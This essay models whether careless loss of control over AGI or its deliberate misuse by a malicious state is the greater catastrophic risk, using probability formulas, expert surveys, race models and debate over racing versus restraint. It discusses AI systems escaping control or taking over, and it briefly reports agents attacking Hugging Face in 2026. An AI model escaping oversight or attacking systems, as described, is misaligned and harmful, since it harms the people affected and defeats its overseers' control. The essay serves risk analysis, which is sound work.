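People who put survival first care most about humanity's long future, and they fear extinction because it is irreversible. But permanent tyranny could also ruin that future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined existential risks to include threats that could "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life" as well as threats of extinction. On this view, *k* is roughly the chance that the tyranny lasts multiplied by the share of the future's value that it would destroy. If the tyranny has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of lasting and would destroy 50 to 100 per cent of that value,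 *k* is between about 0.03 and 0.5. These figures assume that loss of control would destroy all of the future's value. If Davidson is right and an AI would preserve, say, half of it, *k* doubles.

People who put preventing suffering first may rank the outcomes the other way round, because extinction at least ends human suffering. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. If unlimited punishment is 1,000 times as bad as extinction, and a malicious state in control of AGI has a 1 per cent chance of inflicting it, that adds 10 to *k*, or 100 if the chance is 10 per cent. Nobody knows either number, so *k* depends almost entirely on guesses about something that has never happened. The value of *k* would be lower if an escaped AI also caused vast suffering, for example by running huge numbers of programs that could feel pain.

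If only people now alive count, the loss from extinction is about eight billion lives. Caplan notes that the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, yet three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. If a world tyranny killed a quarter of humanity and made the survivors' lives half as good, *k* would be about 0.6. If a milder tyranny ruled a sixth of humanity, killed hardly anyone and made its subjects' lives a fifth worse, *k* would be about 0.03. The value of *k* could exceed 1 if the regime kept people alive to punish them, or if an AI that took over left people alive and fairly comfortable.

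| What matters most | Usual ranking, worst first | Rough value of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival and long future | Extinction, permanent tyranny | 0.03–0.5 |
| Preventing suffering | Vast deliberate suffering, permanent tyranny, extinction | 10–100, with no clear upper limit |
| People now alive | Extinction, tyranny | 0.03–0.6 |

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right can't simply average the ratios. If tyranny is 0.3, 100 and 0.3 times as bad as loss of control under the three views, the average is about 34, which makes tyranny look much worse. But under the same views, loss of control is about 3.3, 0.01 and 3.3 times as bad as tyranny, and the average of about 2.2 makes loss of control look worse. The answer changes because each view measures badness on its own scale, so it is safer to compare the outcomes separately under each view.

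## Combining the estimates

Let *q* be the chance that a malicious state is the first to have AGI, and *c* the chance that the first developer keeps control of it. Let *h* be the chance that a malicious state in control of its AGI causes a catastrophe, and *k* the badness of that catastrophe divided by the badness of a loss of control.

A malicious state has to do three things to cause a catastrophe on purpose. It has to come first, keep control, and use its power for something terrible. Multiplying the three chances and weighting the result by severity gives

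malicious risk = *q* × *c* × *h* × *k*

A developer with ordinary aims causes a catastrophe by coming first and losing control, which gives

careless risk = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *c*)

A malicious state might also build AGI first and lose control of it. The chance of that is *q* × (1 − *c*), which is counted separately for now.

These formulas assume that somebody builds AGI, that only the first builder matters, and that every loss of control is a catastrophe. They also assume that every developer other than a malicious state is careless, and that all developers have the same chance of keeping control. Some of these assumptions are plainly too simple, but the effect of each is easier to see after working through the simple version.

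The values of *k* in the previous section already allow for mild outcomes, so anyone who uses them here should set *h* to 1 to avoid counting the chance of a mild outcome twice.

### Two worked cases

Suppose *q* is 0.1, *h* is 0.8 and *k* is 1. The value of *h* is above the 20 to 70 per cent range for mass killing because a permanent tyranny could be a catastrophe even without mass killing. The two columns differ only in how likely developers are to keep control.

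| Outcome | Control is hard (*c* = 0.3) | Control is easy (*c* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious state keeps control and causes a catastrophe | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Another developer loses control | 0.63 | 0.045 |
| A malicious state loses control | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| No catastrophe | 0.276 | 0.874 |

If control is hard, the careless risk is about 26 times the malicious risk. If control is easy, the malicious risk is greater, but less than twice the careless risk. In both cases, the state is equally likely to build AGI first and equally cruel if it does.

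When AGI is easier to control, a deliberate catastrophe is about three times as likely, because more tyrants can make the AGI do what they want. But the total chance of catastrophe falls from 72 to 13 per cent. When AGI is hard to control, the malicious state is nearly three times as likely to cause a catastrophe by losing control of it as by keeping control.

### The reversal point

Somewhere between these two cases the risks are equal. To find the level of control at which this happens, set *qchk* equal to (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) and solve for *c*:

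*c*\* = (1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + *qhk*)

With the numbers above, *c*\* is 0.9 divided by 0.98, or about 0.92. Carelessness is the greater risk if developers' chance of keeping control is below this value, and malice is the greater risk if it is above. If tyranny is three times as bad as loss of control (*k* = 3), *c*\* falls to 0.79. If *k* stays at 1 but a malicious state has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, *c*\* falls to 0.74.

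In the earlier sections, *q* ranges from 3 to 20 per cent and *c* from 30 to 90 per cent. With *h* at 0.8 and *k* at 1, the reversal point is 0.98 at the lowest value of *q* and 0.83 at the highest. So if the two outcomes are equally bad, carelessness is the greater risk across most of these ranges. Malice is the greater risk only when *q* and *c* are both near the top of their ranges.

People who disagree about values can reach different answers from the same forecasts. This table uses the three views from the previous section, with *q* at 0.1 and *h* at 1.

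| What matters most | *k* | Reversal point |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival and long future | 0.03–0.5 | 0.95 or higher |
| People now alive | 0.03–0.6 | 0.94 or higher |
| Preventing suffering | 10–100 | 0.08–0.47 |

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should worry more about carelessness than malice, unless developers are nearly certain to keep control of AGI. If the main goal is to prevent suffering, malice is the greater worry unless developers usually lose control.

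For the second person, better control may even do more harm than good. If every developer gets better at control, the careless risk falls, but a malicious state becomes more likely to get what it wants. The gain outweighs the loss only if *q* × *h* × *k* is less than 1, so with *q* at 0.1 and *h* at 1, *k* must be below 10. This is a numerical version of the dilemma Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. It applies only to techniques that tyrants can use as easily as everyone else, and values of *k* above 10 are largely guesswork.

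### Which catastrophes count as malicious

If a malicious state loses control of its AGI, we could count the outcome as careless development, as Rob Bensinger proposed, or as malicious because of the builder's motive. Either choice moves the reversal point.

| A malicious state that loses control counts as | Reversal point if *q* = 0.1 | Reversal point if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.93 | 0.81 |
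| Neither | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Malicious | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The choice of classification hardly matters when a malicious state is unlikely to come first, but it matters more as *q* rises. If *q* is 0.5 or more and we classify the risks by motive, malice is the greater risk at every level of control, because the malicious state then accounts for at least half of the losses of control and all of the tyranny.

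### Conditional and overall risk

The most common mistake in comparing the two dangers is confusing conditional risk with overall risk. Conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe if a particular kind of developer builds AGI first. Overall risk is the conditional risk multiplied by the chance that this kind of developer is first.

| | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk, malicious state | 94% | 81% |
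| Conditional risk, other developer | 70% | 5% |
| Overall risk, malicious state | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Overall risk, other developer | 63% | 4.5% |

The rows for the malicious state include the cases in which it loses control. If a malicious state and another developer are equally likely to lose control, the malicious state is always more dangerous, because it may also cause a catastrophe when it keeps control. But other developers can account for most of the overall risk because they are more likely to build AGI first. Similarly, a drunk driver is far more likely than a sober one to crash on a given trip, but most road deaths in the United States happen in crashes that don't involve a drunk driver.

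The overall risk from a developer depends on how likely it is to build AGI first as well as on its conditional risk, which is the chance that it would cause a disaster if it did. A fanatical regime could therefore be far more likely than a company to cause a disaster with AGI and still not be the main danger. Carelessness is the greater overall risk, but it still matters who builds AGI. Moving ten percentage points of the chance of being first from ordinary developers to a malicious state adds 7.6 points to the total risk if control is easy, and 2.4 points if control is hard.

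The right figure depends on the decision. A company deciding how well to protect its model from theft needs the conditional risks, because a theft could change who controls AGI. A foundation dividing its grants between the two problems should start from the overall risks, then ask how much each grant would reduce them.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Some ordinary developers will take adequate precautions. Suppose half of them are careful and keep control 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and keep it 30 per cent of the time. With *q* at 0.1, careless developers lose control in 31.5 per cent of all cases and careful ones in 4.5 per cent. Better precautions could have prevented only 27 of those 31.5 points, because the careless developers would have lost control one time in ten even if they had been careful. Those 27 points are still several times the malicious risk,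 which is at most 8 per cent with these values of *q*, *h* and *k*.

A malicious state may be better or worse than other developers at keeping control of an AGI. If it keeps control half the time and other developers do so 95 per cent of the time, the malicious risk is 0.04 and the careless risk is 0.045, so carelessness is slightly more dangerous. If the state never lost control, the malicious risk would rise to 0.08, but carelessness would still be the greater danger if other developers lost control more than about one time in eleven.

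If a short lead gives little power, developers that build AGI soon after the first also matter. Suppose five ordinary developers do so, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent. A malicious state might have an even chance of being in the same group. If deterrence by its rivals cut *h* from 0.8 to 0.3 and the state kept control 95 per cent of the time, the malicious risk would be about 14 per cent. Both risks are much higher than in the one-builder case with easy control, and carelessness is now the greater risk, although no developer has become less competent. The 23 per cent is probably too high, because developers share methods and suppliers and so tend to fail together. Other developers' AGI might also help to contain one that escaped.

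### Uncertainty about control

Even for someone who has no idea whether control is hard or easy, the careless risk is greater on average. If *c* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.95, the average malicious risk is 0.05 and the average careless risk is about 0.34. This is because the careless risk is much greater than the malicious risk if control is hard, and only slightly smaller if control is easy. The two averages would be equal only for someone about 95 per cent sure that control is easy.

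Multiplying guesses also has problems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, each assuming the previous ones were true. He gave 65 per cent to the claim that people will be able to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands power by 2070, 80 per cent to there being strong incentives to build it, and 40 per cent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. These three multiply to about 21 per cent, and the other three claims reduce the total to roughly 5 per cent. A year later, he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent.

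Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier claims are true, so they may treat the claims as less connected than they are. A world in which a malicious state builds AGI first is probably unusual in other ways. There may have been a war, or somebody may have discovered how to build AGI with far fewer chips. Either could leave less time for safety work, so *c* might be lower in that world than in general. If control is hard, the ratio *k* may also be lower, because an AGI that escapes is then less likely to share any of our values.

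Carlsmith also warns that people are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so a longer list of claims tends to produce a lower total. This could make our estimate of the malicious risk too low relative to the careless risk, because the malicious risk requires three things to happen and the careless risk only two. Carlsmith checked his estimate by regrouping his claims and by restating them in terms of things going well. We can apply the second check here by looking at the chance of no catastrophe, which was 28 per cent when control was hard. A reader who finds that far too low should raise *c*, or question whether every loss of control would be a catastrophe.

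### What experts expect

Few surveys ask experts to compare the two dangers directly. The closest match is an old one, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100 per cent among five scenarios and an "other" category.

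In three of the scenarios, AI systems pursued the wrong goals. These were a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that had learned to seek influence, and AIs that pursued easily measured targets instead of what people cared about. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that AI had made worse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. The average answers imply roughly 45 per cent for the three misalignment scenarios together and 30 per cent for misuse and war.

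Survey respondents estimated the chance of each cause given a catastrophe, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe given a particular builder. In the first worked case, where control is hard, loss of control accounts for 97 per cent of catastrophes and a malicious state in control for only 3 per cent. In the second, the shares are 40 and 60 per cent. A ratio of 45 to 30 corresponds to a *c* of about 0.89. But the match is loose, because misuse includes acts by terrorists, and countries can fight a war without wanting to impose an ideology. The survey researchers also admitted that their scenarios were not cleanly separate.

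Individual estimates varied widely around the averages. Each scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher, while nearly nine in ten researchers gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers all answered more than two years before ChatGPT became popular, so the survey is now mainly useful as history.

A much newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

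| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers | 17% | 7% |

The risks in the top two rows are closer to malice and those in the bottom two to carelessness, but the estimates differ too little to show which danger is greater. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 12 to 25 per cent for concentration of power. The experts expected practical measures to cut the risk from races by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One expert wrote that the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, which makes the problem hard to reverse.

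We can't add up the rows and compare the totals, because the risks overlap. A race could lead to misalignment, and the same weapon could count under more than one risk. Concentration of power includes companies growing rich as well as states turning tyrannical. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the ratings in different rows come from different people.

In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. The scale gave permanent authoritarian rule the same rating as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. This again requires choosing *k*, and the scale partly fixed its value before the experts gave their answers.

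The research group AI Impacts uses larger samples than either of these studies. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. The researchers gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and an average of 18 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

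*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question in the 2023 survey was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent. The question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", whatever the cause, so it includes a catastrophe caused by an escaped AGI as well as a state using an obedient AGI to kill everyone. It is unclear whether a permanent tyranny counts, since the tyrant is human and has not lost power. The answers therefore give a rough estimate of the two dangers combined but don't show which is greater.

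The survey question that comes closest to separating the two dangers asks about human extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put this question to one random group and a question about AI in general to another. The first group's median was 10 per cent, twice the second's. Extinction or disempowerment can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording evidently changed the answers. It changed them by about as much as many people's views differ, so small differences between surveys mean little.

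In the surveys, researchers also rate how much concern various scenarios over the next 30 years deserve. In the 2024 survey, between 69 and 72 per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share thought so of dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent said the same of a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers measure concern rather than probability multiplied by severity, so they don't show that researchers consider malice the greater danger. Authoritarian governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and a researcher can be extremely concerned about that while still thinking an escaped AGI is more likely to end humanity.

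The samples are another reason for caution. Only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio says the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of those companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts, and many work on safety, so they are no more representative than the survey's respondents. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50 per cent before anyone had spoken, which suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

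*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection and wording effects as known weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a stronger objection from critics, who think merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. The question might inflate the total estimate, but it is less clear that it would favour one cause over another.

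The answers from 2024 also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, after those incidents became public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them still saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in the effects of its spread, rather than in uncontrollable AI. People can use AI carelessly as well as maliciously, so this answer doesn't separate the two dangers either. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

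### Three doctrines

Much of the disagreement among prominent experts comes from different values for one or two of the inputs. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts' public statements into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. Two of its four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, but their descriptions of the other camps seem fair.

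Believers in dominance expect superintelligence soon, and they think its first owner will be able to control it and easily disarm every rival. They would therefore set *c* high, and also *h* for a malicious state, because nobody could deter it. They also take China seriously as a contender, which raises *q*. If *q* is 0.3, *c* is 0.95 and *h* and *k* are both 1, the malicious risk is 0.285 and the careless risk is 0.035. Anyone who accepts these inputs will think that who builds superintelligence first matters most.

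People who expect extinction largely agree with those who worry more about a malicious state on how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they think we are not on course to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. Changing *c* in the previous example from 0.95 to 0.05, with everything else fixed, lowers the malicious risk to 0.015 and raises the careless risk to 0.665. The two camps can therefore read the same reports about Chinese chips and American military plans and come to opposite conclusions. Evidence about whether superintelligence can be controlled would do more to settle their dispute than evidence about China.

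Believers in replacement expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the economy or the balance of power between states. On this view, AI would not let one state dominate the rest, and a system that escaped control would do limited damage. The formula has so far treated every loss of control as catastrophic. If the chance of catastrophe after a loss of control is instead *d*, the careless risk becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*d*. If *d* and *h* are both close to zero, both risks are tiny, and *q* and *c* hardly matter. But if *d* is small and *h* is not, malice can be the greater danger even when control often fails. With *q* at 0.1, *h* at 0.8 and *k* at 1, lowering *d* from 1 to 0.1 reduces the reversal point from 0.92 to 0.53. This is close to the position of Caplan, who expected governments to build hostile AI on purpose but doubted that an AI would turn on humanity by itself.

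Amadori and colleagues accept that many people fit more than one doctrine. Some who expect the winner of a race to dominate also see a serious chance that it will lose control of its AI. Some who expect extinction agree that great powers are competing for dominance, and think the competition makes a loss of control more likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. His estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe includes intentional misuse, so we could not infer from it which of the two dangers he thinks is greater, even if it were more precise.

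## Whether fear of a hostile state justifies going faster

A government that hurries to build AGI before a hostile state does may lower *q*, the chance that a malicious state builds it first. But a hurried developer has less time to test and repair its system, so haste probably also lowers *c*, the chance that the first developer keeps control. We can use the reversal point to judge which danger is greater at a given level of control, but not to decide whether to race, because racing changes that level.

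Even a successful race can do more harm than good. Suppose *q* is 0.1, *c* is 0.7, *h* is 0.8 and *k* is 1. If racing halves *q* and doesn't affect control, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 35.6 to 32.8 per cent. That gain disappears if racing also lowers developers' chance of keeping control from 70 to 67 per cent. For anyone who thinks tyranny is ten times as bad as loss of control, the chance of keeping control could fall to about 23 per cent before racing made things worse overall.

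### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

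A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Every team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. It will therefore hold back as long as

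*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise safety to 0.5 and reduce the chance of disaster to 50 per cent.

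Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's, so how much the leader fears the follower makes no difference. If an American company is ahead, its safety depends on how much its Chinese rivals, or the government behind them, would hate an American victory. American politicians who promise to dominate the world with AI are therefore making their own companies' position more dangerous. A fanatical follower might even prefer a disaster to its enemy's victory. The model excludes enmity that strong, but a leader facing such a follower would need a very long lead before it could be careful.

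If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table gives the resulting chances of disaster when *μ* is 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

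| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.8 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Five teams, *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Their own capability | 63% | 52% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% | 79% |

In every column of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. But they later note exceptions, and in this table it is slightly safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They also find that the danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking (a higher *μ*), and usually when teams merge.

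The model is far too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has one race and one winner, and the losers never build anything. A team willing to go slowly can always achieve total safety, which Yudkowsky would deny. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are, and none can spy, steal, negotiate or attack. The leader also uses its whole lead for safety, because it has no other use for it. A real company could use its lead to make a profit or get further ahead.

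### The Manhattan Project

The closest historical case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that another refugee physicist, Leo Szilard, had largely written. It warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many physicists who joined the project assumed that Germany had a head start. It was reasonable to begin, because nobody could then rule out a Nazi bomb.

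The race to build an atomic bomb turned out to be mostly one-sided. The German army decided against an industrial effort in early 1942, months before the US Army took charge of the American one. The Allies assumed the worst about what they couldn't see, so their ignorance made them less careful, whereas ignorance makes teams in the model more careful.

In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied intelligence mission, read captured German papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned at about the same time that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left the Los Alamos laboratory in December. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped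 one on Hiroshima in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed up the work than after the German surrender.

By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the committee overseeing the project had already discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943. The government had spent about two billion dollars, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Some of these may have been good reasons to finish the bomb, but none of them had persuaded Rotblat to help build it. If fear of a hostile state starts an AGI project, someone outside the project should be able to check whether the fear is still justified, and to stop the work if it isn't.

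In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that such a fire could not spread. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Nobody can yet do a calculation like Bethe's for AGI, so a government that shared Compton's attitude would find it hard to justify a race.

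### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky named two sides of the modern argument in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021). People with a "competition" frame focus on who will be in charge when AI starts to automate science, and want the right country or company to lead. People with a "caution" frame focus on how the change will happen, and fear that developers will rush it. The same action can look vital in one frame and harmful in the other. For example, investing in a laboratory with sensible managers could help it lead, but it also makes AI arrive sooner.

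Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome, followed by a world in which rival powers with very advanced technology race to outgrow one another and perhaps go to war. He thought a negotiated settlement would be better than either, and a long period of reflection before anyone did anything irreversible would be best. But he added that a struggle between rival powers could be worse than misaligned AI if it put people who deliberately inflict suffering in charge.

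Karnofsky took both frames seriously but worried that people would overrate competition, because helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing an impersonal failure, people are overconfident about which side is good, and speeding up a favourite laboratory can make them rich. These are good reasons to be suspicious of our own enthusiasm for racing, but they don't show that racing is wrong. Karnofsky thought a better answer would depend partly on how hard alignment is. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

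Someone who fears both a hostile state and careless development might want one country to hurry now, so that it has a long enough lead to be careful later.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and feared that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent. But he also took misalignment seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He meant that the leader could pause at the critical moment to work on alignment and still finish first. He thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

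Amodei gives a more detailed version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He worries that a lead in AI could keep growing and that a country that fell behind might never catch up. A balance of power does not reassure him much either, because autocracies that could not conquer one another could still each crush their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest concern, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

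Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the basic recipe is so simple that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others soon will. He expects authoritarian states to carry on even if all the companies in democracies stopped, and he sees no way to make those states stop. He would instead refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. He thinks China is several years behind in producing such chips in large numbers, and that this delay would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

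This argument is better than a simple call for speed because it distinguishes being ahead from going fast. A lead grows when the leader speeds up or the follower slows down, but only the first leaves the leader less time for precautions. Fear of a hostile state is therefore a much better reason to restrict its access to chips than to shorten safety tests.

The argument still depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training used up about a twentieth of a seven-month lead over China. American companies also compete with each other. The blogger Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier. Each company's closest rival is the other, not a Chinese laboratory, so neither can use much of the American lead without falling behind the other unless both slow down together.

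### The case for restraint

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody can win the race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone. Their main reason, which Yudkowsky already gave in 2004, is that nobody knows how to give such a system the aims its builders intend. On this view *c* is close to zero, and it makes no difference whether the Americans or the Chinese come first. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, with inspectors watching every large collection of advanced chips. They would let governments destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort.

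Their conclusion depends on near-certainty that control will fail. If developers have even a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, it still matters who they are. Amodei also objects to the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says that real models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. But he accepts that some of those characters could be dangerous, and that misalignment is a real risk.

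In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for restraint using premises that are easier to accept. For much of their argument, they grant that AGI is possible soon, that it would give a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing think these premises create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The table gives the payoffs to one country, with the changes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose.

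| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

If both countries race, each can expect a worse outcome because a race makes catastrophe more likely. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it. Safety tests would also be less useful, because they help only if the developer is willing to stop when a model fails, and a developer in a race is less willing to stop. Supporters of racing reply that better models also help with alignment research. But laws and treaties also take time, and better models speed those up much less.

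Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower benefit to racing alone because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. An AI at a hypothetical level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A rival falling behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If the leader's AI improved itself fast enough to pull far ahead, the leader would be more likely to lose control of it.

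Even with these changes, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 per cent to below 60. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs means much. They also point out that extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen the case for restraint. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

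That certainty would be hard to justify today, since there is little sign that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. The United States might then lose, or the race might start a war. Because AI is harder to count than missiles, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A country might also attack a rival's data centres to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

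They also question Aschenbrenner's plan. For it to work, China would have to wait while the United States built superintelligence, and the United States would then have to intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to care enough about alignment to use its lead to work on the problem, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

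### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

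His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, democracies would try to extend this coordination to authoritarian governments.

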